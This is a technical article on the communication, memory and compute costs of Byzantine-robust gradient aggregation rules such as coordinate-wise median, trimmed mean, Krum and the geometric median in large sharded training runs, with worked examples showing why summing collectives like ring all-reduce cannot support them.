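# Computational and Communication Cost of Robust Gradient Aggregation at Billion-Parameter Scale

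## Gradient averaging in large training runs, and the rules proposed to replace it

Robust gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results. Ordinary training averages the results, and a single wrong result, if it is large enough, can move the average any distance. Since 2017, researchers have proposed a series of replacements for averaging, most of which use medians or distances between the results. Large training runs use thousands of processors, often spread over several data centres, as *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (Weintraub, Banner and Orda, 2025) describes. The software that connects these processors adds the results together in transit, which makes the proposed rules awkward to use because they need each result separately.

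### Data-parallel training

A neural network can be treated here as a list of d adjustable numbers, called parameters, with d in the billions for large models. Each training step runs the network on a batch of examples, measures its error, and computes the gradient, a list of d numbers that gives how fast the error increases as each parameter increases. The step then uses the gradient to move each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

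This work divides easily, because the gradient of a large batch is the average of the gradients of its parts. In data-parallel training each of n workers holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own examples. The workers then combine their gradients, so that every copy takes the same step and all copies stay identical, a scheme that *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) sets out for PyTorch, the most common training software. In symbols,

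θ ← θ − γ · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

where θ is the parameter list, γ the step size and xᵢ the update from worker i. An update is whatever vector of d numbers a worker contributes to the exchange. Usually it is a gradient. Workers with slow connections between them may instead train alone for a number of steps and then send the total change in their parameters, which the field calls a pseudo-gradient. The letter f stands for the number of corrupted workers, and ε = f/n for their share.

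### Four network operations

Older systems averaged gradients on a parameter server. Each worker sent its gradient to this machine and fetched the new parameters from it. Traffic at the server becomes the bottleneck as a cluster grows, and *Dive into Big Model Training* (Liu and Jiang, 2022) reports that all-reduce, in which the GPUs add up the gradients among themselves, is faster for most training tasks. Research on robust aggregation mostly kept the server. In the standard algorithm, as described in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a trusted server collects n separate gradients and applies a robust rule to them.

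All-reduce is one of four operations that matter here. In an example with three GPUs as workers, each worker's vector is split into three equal pieces. Worker 1 starts with a₁, a₂, a₃, worker 2 with b₁, b₂, b₃, and worker 3 with c₁, c₂, c₃. For all-gather, each worker instead starts with a single piece, a, b or c.

| Operation | Worker 1 afterwards | Worker 2 afterwards | Worker 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
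| All-reduce | a₁+b₁+c₁, a₂+b₂+c₂, a₃+b₃+c₃ | the same | the same |
| Reduce-scatter | a₁+b₁+c₁ | a₂+b₂+c₂ | a₃+b₃+c₃ |
| All-gather | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| All-to-all | a₁, b₁, c₁ | a₂, b₂, c₂ | a₃, b₃, c₃ |

Gradient averaging uses an all-reduce that sums its inputs. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its communication library also supports other ways of combining them, such as taking the maximum. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* notes that a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives the same result as an all-reduce. The common ring method of all-reduce consists of those two phases.

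Reduce-scatter and all-to-all both assign worker 1 the first third of the vector. After an all-to-all, worker 1 holds three separate versions of that third, one from each worker, and can compute their median. NVIDIA's *Collective Communication Functions* specifies that these are stored in the order of their senders. A reduce-scatter leaves worker 1 with only their sum, which is not enough to compute the median.

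### Sharded training

Training wastes memory when every GPU keeps a full copy of the parameters, the gradient and the optimizer state, which consists of the running statistics that modern training methods keep for each parameter. A family of methods called ZeRO splits these into shards and gives each GPU one shard. *FCDP* (2026) lists the stages: ZeRO-1 shards the optimizer state, ZeRO-2 also shards the gradients, and ZeRO-3 also shards the parameters, which makes it the default for the largest models. PyTorch's version is Fully Sharded Data Parallel, or FSDP.

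Under full sharding, a training step goes layer by layer. Before a GPU computes a layer, an all-gather assembles that layer's parameters from all the shards, and the GPU frees this copy afterward. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, runs from the last layer to the first and gathers the parameters again. As soon as the GPUs have their gradients for a layer, a reduce-scatter sums them and leaves each GPU with its own shard of the sum. Each GPU then discards the parameters and gradients outside its shard, as *LoCo* (2024) describes. When the backward pass ends, each GPU uses its shard of the summed gradient to update its shard of the parameters.

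So the software never assembles any worker's whole update in one place. Even the GPU that computes the update discards the early pieces before it computes the late ones. ZeRO-2 handles parameters differently, but it also splits the all-reduce into a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that the optimizer step runs between the two, so the all-gather distributes updated parameters instead of gradients.

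Small models can still be trained without sharding. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used plain replication with all-reduce for its Portuguese language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and FSDP for its 3.7-billion-parameter model.

Many runs mix the two schemes. In hybrid sharding, GPUs form groups, each group holds one complete sharded copy of the model, and an all-reduce across the groups follows the reduce-scatter inside each group. *SS-HSDP* (2026) describes this data flow. The step between groups is a natural place to apply a robust rule, while keeping the plain sum inside each group.

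### How one worker moves an average

Suppose five workers train a model with two parameters, and worker 5 is corrupted.

| Worker | Update |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 2.1) |
| 2 | (1.1, 1.8) |
| 3 | (1.3, 2.2) |
| 4 | (0.7, 1.9) |
| 5 (corrupted) | (−9, −18) |

The four honest updates average (1, 2). Adding worker 5's corrupted update changes the average to (−1, −2), which reverses the sign of the honest average, so the training step increases the error it should reduce. To make the average of all five equal a target U, worker 5 sends 5U minus the sum of the other four updates, which here is (−5, −10) − (4, 8) = (−9, −18).

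Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general result. Take any rule of the form λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ with fixed non-zero weights. For any target U, the last worker can send

xₙ = (U − λ₁x₁ − … − λₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the output is U. No linear rule therefore tolerates even one corrupted worker. Unequal weights do not help, and neither do more honest workers, since the attacker only has to send a longer vector. An attacker who cannot read the other updates loses some precision, but a vector a million times longer than the rest still decides the result.

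The proof depends on the weights being fixed in advance, so it does not cover rules that compute the weights from the updates. Such a rule can give zero weight to an update far from all others, or shorten long updates before adding them, as CenteredClip does.

### Who might be corrupted

The literature calls a worker Byzantine if it may send anything. The term comes from the "Byzantine generals" problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, give the usual modern definition: the worker may act from malice or by accident, has access to the other workers' vectors and to the aggregation rule, and may coordinate with other Byzantine workers. This is deliberately more pessimistic than a hardware fault such as a broken memory chip would require, so that a guarantee against a Byzantine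 worker also covers every milder fault.

In a large training run, the mildest case is a faulty machine. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of their paper, adds software bugs and biased local data. A replica or whole site under an attacker's control is much worse, because it can behave as badly as the definition allows. An attacker on the link between two sites may also alter honest updates in transit. To the receiving machine, this looks the same as a corrupted sender, although ordinary message authentication would catch it with less overhead than any aggregation rule.

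Updates lost at random are a smaller problem because they leave the expected average unchanged, whereas a Byzantine worker chooses the direction of the error. Weintraub and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 64 accelerators while randomly dropping shard transfers. At a loss rate of 10%, validation perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better) rose from 10.65 to 10.78.

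Allouah and colleagues recall that no algorithm can guarantee a good model once f/n reaches one half. If the updates split into two equal groups, the server cannot tell from the data which group is honest.

### The rules

Yin and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. Write xᵢ[k] for the k-th coordinate of worker i's update. The coordinate-wise median is the vector M with

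M[k] = median of x₁[k], …, xₙ[k].

The trimmed mean sorts the n values of each coordinate, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2f:

T[k] = (x₍f+1₎[k] + … + x₍n−f₎[k]) / (n − 2f)

where x₍j₎[k] is the j-th smallest value of coordinate k. In both rules an extreme value counts only as "high" or "low", and its size has no effect.

Distance-based rules compare whole updates. The obvious first attempt is to pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding workers defeat it: one sends a vector so remote that the centre of all the updates moves far away, and the other sends that new centre. Searching for the tightest cluster of n − f updates is safer, but the number of clusters to check grows exponentially. Their own rule, Krum, is a compromise that ignores the distant updates. It gives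 each worker the score

s(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ

and outputs the single update with the lowest score. The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. Some later papers, among them *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), count one neighbour more, which rarely changes the choice.

Krum throws away the work of n − 1 workers at every step. Multi-Krum keeps more of it by averaging the m updates with the lowest scores:

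MK = (1/m) · (sum of the m lowest-scoring updates).

The 2017 paper proved robustness only for a slower variant, which runs Krum m times and removes the selected gradient each time. It left open whether the one-pass version is robust, but practitioners used that version anyway. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that the one-pass version is robust.

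The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

G = the v that minimises ‖v − x₁‖ + … + ‖v − xₙ‖.

The same formula with squared distances would give the ordinary mean. Because the distances here are not squared, each update pulls on v with the same force however far away it is, so a distant update has no extra influence. G need not equal any worker's update. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) states that the exact value of G may be impractical to compute and proves that an approximate version is also robust.

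### The rules on the five workers

The sorted values for the first coordinate are −9, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, so the median is 0.9. The sorted values for the second are −18, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, so the median is 1.9. The resulting update, (0.9, 1.9), combines one value from worker 1 with one from worker 4, and no worker sent that pair.

With n = 5 and f = 1, Krum scores each worker by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. Worker 1 lies at squared distance 0.08 from worker 4 and 0.13 from worker 2, so its score is 0.21. Workers 2, 3 and 4 score 0.30, 0.37 and 0.25, and the corrupted worker scores about 984. Krum outputs worker 1's update unchanged because it has the lowest score.

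The last column below gives the bias, meaning the distance between a rule's output and the honest average (1, 2).

| Rule | Output | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−1, −2) | 4.47 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.9, 1.9) | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | (0.9, 1.93) | 0.12 |
| Krum | (0.9, 2.1) | 0.14 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Geometric median | (0.93, 1.92) | 0.10 |

This attack is crude and makes the rules, especially Multi-Krum, look more robust than they are. *Fixing by Mixing* uses a worst-case measure instead. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every set of n updates and every choice of n − f of them as the honest ones, the squared bias is at most κ times the honest variance (the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their own average). No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f).

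For 100 workers with 10 corrupted, that floor is 0.125, and the paper's bound for the trimmed mean is 0.84. Bareilles and colleagues derive bounds that put the best possible κ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. A κ above 1 means the output can lie further from the honest average than a typical honest update does. Krum returns a single worker's update, so it would be about that far off even with no attacker, which makes a κ above 1 less serious for Krum than it sounds.

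### What counts as a worker

None of these formulas defines a worker, which could be one GPU, one replica of the model or one site. This choice determines n, the number of workers. In a run on 1,024 GPUs, arranged as 16 replicas of 64 GPUs across four sites, n could be 1,024, 16 or 4.

| Worker | n | f if ten GPUs in ten different replicas fail | f if an attacker takes one site |
|---|---|---|---|
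| GPU | 1,024 | 10 | 256 |
| Replica | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Site | 4 | 3 or 4 | 1 |

Robust rules tolerate scattered faults better when each worker contains fewer GPUs. Ten scattered bad GPUs are 1% of the workers in the first row but more than half in the second, because one bad GPU spoils the sum for its whole replica. No rule can help when more than half the workers are bad. A captured site is a quarter of the workers in every row, but Krum's condition n > 2f + 2 holds for 16 replicas and fails for four sites.

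A single GPU cannot always serve as a worker. Very large models often split the computation of one update over several GPUs (tensor and pipeline parallelism, which Liu and Jiang describe), so no single GPU has a complete update to evaluate. Smaller workers also send noisier updates. Blanchard and colleagues note that averaging a gradient over more examples divides its random error by the square root of their number, so the update from a 64-GPU replica has about an eighth of the noise of one GPU's. Noise affects security as well as speed. When it is large relative to the true gradient, their guarantee for Krum no longer holds, and Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the result.

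## Why ring all-reduce and reduce-scatter cannot compute a median or a distance

A robust rule has to compare each worker's update with the others, whether a worker is a GPU, a replica or a site. Ring all-reduce adds the updates together before the rule can compare them. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce* (Fazel, Burchard and Liebeherr, 2026) describes the procedure. The n workers form a circle, and each cuts its update into n equal pieces and sends data only to the next worker. In the reduce-scatter phase, each worker receives a piece from the worker behind it, adds its own version of that piece, and passes on the result. After n − 1 steps, each worker holds the finished sum of one piece. The all-gather phase then takes another n − 1 steps to pass the finished sums around the circle to every worker. In total, each worker sends less than twice the length of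 its own update, however many workers there are.

### Three workers, step by step

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing*. Worker 1 has the update [5, 2, −10], worker 2 has [8, −4, 7] and worker 3 has [9, 3, 8]. Each update is split into three pieces of one number each. Worker 1 sends to worker 2, worker 2 to worker 3, and worker 3 to worker 1.

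| Step | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce-scatter, step 1 | third entry: receives 8, adds −10, gets −2 | first entry: receives 5, adds 8, gets 13 | second entry: receives −4, adds 3, gets −1 |
| Reduce-scatter, step 2 | second entry: receives −1, adds 2, gets 1 | third entry: receives −2, adds 7, gets 5 | first entry: receives 13, adds 9, gets 22 |
| All-gather, step 1 | receives the first sum, 22 | receives the second sum, 1 | receives the third sum, 5 |
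| All-gather, step 2 | receives the third sum, 5 | receives the first sum, 22 | receives the second sum, 1 |

Every worker ends with the sum [22, 1, 5] and divides it by three to get the average. For the third entry, worker 3 sends 8 to worker 1, which adds −10 and sends −2 to worker 2. Worker 2 then adds 7 to get 5. It receives only the −2, which would be the same if the other two workers' values were −1 and −1 instead of 8 and −10.

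Now suppose worker 1 is corrupted and its third entry is −200 instead of −10. Worker 3 sends 8, worker 1 adds −200 and sends −192, and worker 2 adds 7 to get −185. The average falls from about 1.7 to about −61.7. The median stays at 7, the middle value of both (−10, 7, 8) and (−200, 7, 8).

### Equal sums, different medians

No calculation on the total of −185 can recover that 7. The proof needs only two sets of values for the third entry.

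| Values from the three workers | Sum | Median | Largest distance between two workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200, 7, 8 | −185 | 7 | 208 |
| −62, −62, −61 | −185 | −62 | 1 |

In the first row, two workers have the value 7 and the third is far away. In the second row, all three have −62. The median is 7 in the first row and −62 in the second, but the two rows have the same sum, so any function of the sum returns the same answer for both. The sum therefore does not determine the median or the distances between workers.

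A ring of three leaks slightly more than the sum. Once worker 1 has the honest total for the third entry, 5, it can subtract its own −10 and the 8 it received from worker 3, which leaves worker 2's value, 7. With four or more workers this no longer works, because every worker knows at least two of the others' values only as a sum.

### What a reduction operator needs

The workers could combine their values with something other than addition, but NVIDIA's communication library has no built-in median. The Message Passing Interface (MPI), a long-established standard for communication between processors, lets programmers write their own operators. The MPI Forum's *7.9.5. User-Defined Reduction Operations* sets out the conditions, which apply to all-reduce and reduce-scatter alike. The operator takes two lists of equal length and returns one list of that length. It must also be associative, which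 means that the grouping does not affect the result:

(a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c)

Associativity lets the machines combine partial results in any grouping, and the fixed length keeps the messages from growing. Addition meets both conditions. For example, (8 − 10) + 7 and 8 + (−10 + 7) both equal 5, so the grouping doesn't matter. Minimum and maximum also meet both conditions, since the smallest of several groups' minimums is the overall minimum.

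A ring cannot compute a median by combining values two at a time. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so for the values 8, −10 and 7, a ring that took medians instead of sums would turn 8 and −10 into −1, and then −1 and 7 into 3. Grouping the last two values first gives −1.5 and then 3.25. The correct median is 7. With the corrupted −200 in place of −10, the ring's result would be −44.5. The pairwise median gives little protection against corrupted values because it is an average with unequal weights.

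An operator could carry more than one number per parameter. *Data Cube* (Gray, Bosworth and colleagues, 1996) explains when this helps in databases. Sums, counts, minimums and maximums combine directly. An average needs only two numbers, the sum and the count, however many values it covers. For a median, no fixed size is enough. Suppose a partial result covers three values, a < b < c, and two more values are still to come. The median of all five is a if both new values are very low, c if both are very high, and b if there is one of each. The partial result therefore has to keep all three values, and the same argument works for any number of values.

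The trimmed mean is a partial exception. Gray and colleagues list "the N largest values" among the functions with a fixed-size summary, so a partial result could carry the f largest values, the f smallest and the sum of the rest. That is 2f + 1 numbers per parameter. For f = 1, it is three numbers regardless of the number of workers. For an odd number of workers n, the median is the trimmed mean with f = (n − 1)/2. In that case 2f + 1 equals n, so the summary is no smaller than the full set of workers' values.

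This version of the trimmed mean handles a worker with bad data, but it fails against a Byzantine worker, which can write an enormous number into the field for the sum of the rest, where no trimming takes place. A median found by repeated counting has the same weakness. The workers pick a trial value, count how many of their own values lie above it, and adjust it until they find the median. Each worker should add 0 or 1 to the count, but the network delivers only the total, so a Byzantine worker can add 1,000 instead.

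### Distances between updates

Krum and the other distance-based rules run into a similar problem. The squared distance between two updates is

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ

Each worker can compute the squared length of its own update, but the last term multiplies two updates together and needs both in the same place. Sums do give the total over all pairs:

sum over pairs of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = n (‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²) − ‖x₁ + … + xₙ‖²

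For the three original updates, this is 3 × 412 − 510 = 726. The separate squared distances are 334 between workers 1 and 2, 341 between workers 1 and 3, and 51 between workers 2 and 3. These distances clearly show that worker 1 is the outlier. Krum needs them as input because the total measures only how much the workers disagree overall.

Gillespie (2026), in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, tested whether multi-Krum can work from partial results. Given six random vectors of 200 numbers each, with f = 1, multi-Krum selected three. Running it on the first five vectors, and then on the survivors plus the sixth, selected a different set of three. This one counterexample is enough to show that multi-Krum cannot serve as a reduction operator, which has to work for every input.

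Floating-point addition is not strictly associative either, since rounding depends on the order. The MPI Forum's *7.9.1. Reduce* allows for this and warns that a different order may change the result. The change is usually tiny for a sum, but Gillespie shows that it can be much larger for multi-Krum, because when two updates have almost equal scores, a rounding error can determine which of them enters the average. If the rule averages five updates and the two candidates differ by 1 in some coordinate, that coordinate of the output changes by 0.2. So even if every worker had all the updates, two workers running the rule with slightly different arithmetic could end up with different models.

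### Keeping the values separate

For operations that programs cannot treat as associative, the MPI Forum suggests gathering all the inputs at one process, applying the operation there, and sending the result back if the others need it, which is how a parameter server works.

Yerrapragada (2021), in *Distributed Robust Learning*, kept the ring but had each worker append its piece to the incoming message instead of adding it. In a ring of five, the messages grow from one version of a piece to four, and each worker ends up with all five versions of one piece. In the thesis's worked example, these are 0.12, 0.69, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.68, with 0.12 from the corrupted worker. Multi-Krum with m = 2 selects 0.69 and 0.71 and returns 0.70. The addition at each step, rather than the ring itself, therefore rules out the median and Krum, and removing it makes the messages grow with the number of workers.

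### Reduce-scatter and summing switches

Sharded training stops the ring after the reduce-scatter phase. In the three-worker example, worker 1 then holds the second sum, worker 2 the third and worker 3 the first. The workers never exchange these sums, because the later all-gather carries parameters. Each worker therefore has less information than after a full all-reduce. For example, worker 1 received the 8 that worker 3 sent for the third entry, but it does not receive the third sum, so it cannot subtract the 8 from it.

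Some networks do the adding in their switches, the devices that route data between machines. NVIDIA builds this function, called SHARP, into its switch chips and describes it as moving all-reduce and similar operations from the servers into the network. SHARP organises the switches in trees, and a network of Quantum-2 switches supports up to 1,023 trees, according to NVIDIA's manual.

Suppose workers 1 and 2 are attached to one switch, and worker 3 to the switch above it. The lower switch adds [5, 2, −10] and [8, −4, 7] and sends [13, −2, −3] upward. The upper switch adds [9, 3, 8] and sends [22, 1, 5] back down. No worker receives any individual number from another worker's update, so each receives even less information about the others' updates than it would in a ring. The lower switch saves traffic by combining two vectors into one of the same length before sending it upward, and forwarding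 both to preserve the individual updates would eliminate that saving.

### Altered partial sums

Summing also hides who caused an error. In a ring, every worker relays other workers' contributions and can change them. Suppose worker 1's own gradient is honest, with −10 as its third entry, but it passes on −192 instead of −2. Worker 2 cannot tell whether worker 1's own entry was −200, worker 3's was −182, or worker 1 tampered with the running total. The final sum is −185 in every case. A digital signature would prove that worker 1 sent the −192, but not how it was computed.

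With plain averaging, tampering with a partial sum gives the attacker no extra power over the total, since worker 1 could have entered −200 as its own value. Tampering becomes a separate danger when a scheme limits each worker's contribution. If 1,000 workers may each contribute between −10 and 10, a partial sum near the end of the ring can legitimately reach several thousand, so the last relay can shift it by far more than 10 without producing an impossible number. BRACE, the method Fang and colleagues propose for rings, adds up only the signs of the gradients. They assume that corrupted workers relay partial sums faithfully and leave enforcement to a separate integrity system.

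A corrupted worker can also interfere with the all-gather phase. In the example, worker 3 receives the finished third sum, 5, and should send it to worker 1. If it sends 50 instead, worker 1 applies [22, 1, 50] while the others apply [22, 1, 5], and the copies of the model are no longer identical.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) uses a different form, butterfly all-reduce, partly for this reason. Each worker sends each piece of its update directly to the one worker responsible for aggregating that piece. The other workers therefore know who is responsible if an aggregate is wrong, but they still need a way to detect the error.

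### Published claims about the mismatch

Several of these works say that robust rules fit large training runs badly. Gorbunov and colleagues write that most Byzantine-tolerant protocols either send every update through a trusted server or increase the network load several times over. Fang and colleagues call the server-based rules "inapplicable" to ring all-reduce, because workers communicate only with their neighbours and never see the other updates in full. This is true when the ring adds updates together, but Yerrapragada had already run Krum on a ring by appending them.

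The broadest claim comes from *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024), a survey of ways to train very large models across machines whose owners do not trust each other. Long finds that recent robust methods add surprisingly little overhead but "do not generalize to sharded training", and gives no argument for the second point. The argument from sums supports a narrower claim, that the median and Krum cannot run inside the reduce-scatter that sharded training normally uses. It does not rule out replacing the reduce-scatter with an all-to-all, which does no summing.

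## Traffic, memory and arithmetic when every update is kept separate

Keeping the updates separate requires network traffic, memory and arithmetic, and each grows differently with the number of workers. The example here is a model of 70 billion parameters trained by 16 workers, each a full replica of the model running on several GPUs. An update has 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, so its size S is 140 GB. Each replica has a single network link that carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second in each direction.

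### Traffic

In a ring all-reduce, a worker sends pieces of size S/n. It sends n − 1 of them in the reduce-scatter phase and another n − 1 in the all-gather phase, so its total is

2S(n − 1)/n

With 16 workers, the exchange consists of 30 pieces of 8.75 GB each, or about 262 GB. At 50 GB per second, it takes at least 5 seconds.

A worker that runs a median or Krum for itself needs all the other updates in full. An all-gather of whole updates delivers them, and each worker then receives

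S(n − 1)

In the example, that is 2.1 TB, which takes 42 seconds to receive. Better routing does not shorten this, because 15 separate updates have to enter through the same link.

The all-gather therefore moves n/2 times as much data as the ring. Its total grows by 140 GB with each new worker, while the ring's stays below 2S.

| Workers | Ring all-reduce, per worker | All-gather, per worker | Space for all updates |
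|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 210 GB, 4 seconds | 420 GB, 8 seconds | 560 GB |
| 16 | 262 GB, 5 seconds | 2.1 TB, 42 seconds | 2.2 TB |
| 64 | 276 GB, 6 seconds | 8.8 TB, 3 minutes | 9.0 TB |
| 1,024 | 280 GB, 6 seconds | 143 TB, 48 minutes | 143 TB |

The row for four workers looks cheap, but four workers are too few for Krum to tolerate even one corrupted worker.

With a central server, each worker sends its 140 GB once, which is less than in the ring, but the server receives nS, or 2.24 TB. That takes 45 seconds over one 400 Gb/s link. The server also has to return the result to 16 workers, which is another 2.24 TB if it sends each of them a separate copy. With a coordinate-wise rule, the two transfers can overlap because the server can return the first finished coordinates while later ones are still arriving. Krum can't produce a result until all the data has arrived, so the exchange takes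 about 90 seconds.

Servers reached this limit with much smaller models. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) points to scaling problems in the major frameworks with only eight workers, even on 56 Gb/s links. The networks were about the size of ResNet-50, an image classifier with some 24 million parameters.

Whether 42 seconds is long depends on how long the rest of the training step takes. According to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an ordinary dense model needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) that it trains on. A batch of 4 million tokens then takes

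6 × 70 billion × 4 million ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations

If each replica has eight GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the 128 GPUs finish the batch in about 13 seconds. NVIDIA reports similar rates for its GB200 and GB300 systems, from 0.92 to 1.23 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The ring's 5 seconds can partly overlap with those 13, since the GPUs can send the gradients of the last layers while still computing earlier ones. Many runs split a worker's batch into parts and add up the gradients, so only the last part's backward pass overlaps with the exchange. The all-gather takes three times as long as the whole computation, so overlapping cannot hide it.

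More links shorten both transfers. With 64 GPUs per replica and a 400 Gb/s link for each GPU, the ring takes 0.08 seconds and the all-gather 0.66 seconds. But computation also shrinks, to 1.6 seconds, so the all-gather would still lengthen each step by as much as 40%.

Over a slow link between distant sites, at 10 Gb/s per replica, the ring takes three and a half minutes and the all-gather takes 28. Workers on such links would normally exchange pseudo-gradients instead, perhaps once every 100 steps. With eight GPUs per replica, 100 steps take about 22 minutes to compute, so the ring would add 16% to the training time and the all-gather would more than double it.

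An all-to-all exchange, in which each worker receives only one shard of every update, reduces traffic to the level of a ring all-reduce. Compression also reduces traffic, by shrinking S.

### Memory

Averaging needs little memory because a machine can add each update to a running sum as it arrives and then free the space. Computing a median requires all the values for a parameter, so the simplest program stores all n updates. For 16 replicas that is 2.24 TB, the memory of 28 GPUs with 80 GB each. If every replica runs the rule for itself, each one needs that much.

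A coordinate-wise rule can avoid most of this memory use by working layer by layer. The last layer's gradient is ready first, so the workers can exchange it, take the median for each parameter, keep the result and delete the 16 versions before the next layer's gradient is ready. If the model has 80 layers of equal size, one layer's gradient takes up 1.75 GB and its 16 versions 28 GB, one-eightieth of the full set. Splitting the layers into smaller blocks reduces memory use further. The traffic stays the same because all 16 versions of every layer's gradient still cross the network.

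Krum and the other distance-based rules cannot finish a layer at a time. The distances themselves are no problem, since a squared distance is a sum over layers:

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = (layer 80's part) + (layer 79's part) + … + (layer 1's part)

With 16 workers there are 120 pairs, so a machine can keep 120 running totals and add to them as each layer arrives. But it still has to store every worker's layers until the end, because Krum returns one worker's complete update, and the choice isn't final until layer 1, the last to arrive, has been added to the totals. A corrupted worker could agree closely with the others on the first 79 layers to arrive and then send enormous values for the last one. Krum would then have to switch to another worker, which is possible only if the machine still has that worker's earlier layers.

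The receiving machine can save memory by deleting each layer after using it to update the distances, then requesting the selected update again. For Krum, this adds 140 GB of traffic. Every worker would also have to keep its own update until the machine has made its selection, although sharded training normally discards gradients layer by layer. A Byzantine worker could send a harmless update the first time and a different one the second, so the receiving machine would need to keep a cryptographic hash of each original to detect the change.

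### Arithmetic

Computing the median or the trimmed mean means examining n values for each of d parameters, which takes on the order of nd operations, or nd log n if the program fully sorts the values. Krum compares every worker's update with every other, which takes on the order of n²d operations.

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps in Krum, of which only the distance calculations involve the long vectors. The sorting handles n numbers per worker, which is negligible beside 70 billion parameters. This is consistent with the total of n²(d + log n) given in *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020).

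Bulyan, a more conservative rule, combines Krum with a median and requires n ≥ 4f + 3. *Flag Aggregator* (Almasi, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) describes Bulyan as running a rule such as Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates. For each parameter, Bulyan then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. With 16 workers and f = 3, it selects ten updates and averages four values per parameter.

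*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) runs Krum repeatedly but computes the distances only in the first round. Later rounds only update the scores, so ten runs need not take ten times the computation of one, and the total stays of order n²d.

The geometric median has no direct formula. The usual method, Weiszfeld's algorithm, starts from a guess v and repeatedly replaces it with an average of the updates, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from v. In the earlier example of five workers with one corrupted, if v starts at the ordinary mean, (−1, −2), the first three passes give (0.41, 0.82), (0.82, 1.67) and (0.90, 1.87), and further passes approach (0.93, 1.92). The corrupted update is far from v, so its weight is small from the start and shrinks as v moves towards the honest group.

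Each pass takes about 5nd operations, 3nd for the distances and the rest for the weighted average. The number of passes depends on the accuracy required. All n updates must stay available until the last pass, as with spectral filters, which also go over the data several times.

The following table estimates the work per parameter for 16 workers with f = 3, counting a comparison as one operation.

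| Rule | Order of cost | Operations per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | nd | 15 |
| Median | nd | about 60 |
| Trimmed mean | nd | about 70 |
| Krum | n²d | 360 |
| Bulyan, with distances computed once | n²d | about 400 |
| Geometric median | nd per pass | 80 per pass |

Ten passes of the geometric median would take 800 operations per parameter, more than twice as many as Krum. With 1,024 workers, Krum's distances take about 1.6 million operations per parameter, while ten passes of the geometric median take about 51,000.

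### Krum's distances against a training step

Krum's 360 operations per parameter are tiny compared with the training step. Each pair of workers needs three operations per parameter (subtract, square and add), and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Dividing the total by the 6dT operations of a training step on T tokens gives

1.5 n(n − 1)d / 6dT = n(n − 1) / 4T

The number of parameters cancels, so Krum's relative overhead does not grow with model size. In a step with 4 million tokens, computing the distances adds 0.0015% to the arithmetic with 16 workers and 6.5% with 1,024.

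These percentages assume that the cluster computes each distance once. If every worker instead computes all the distances itself after a plain all-gather, the overhead is n times larger. For 16 workers it is still negligible, at 0.024%, but with 1,024 workers, each one would spend 67 times as long on distances as on its share of the training step.

Krum's relative overhead is higher for mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Training computation depends on the parameters active for each token, while the gradient covers all parameters. NVIDIA gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This raises Krum's overhead by a factor of about 18.5. The overhead is still only 0.03% with 16 workers, but it reaches 121% with 1,024 workers, so computing the distances would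 take more arithmetic than the training itself.

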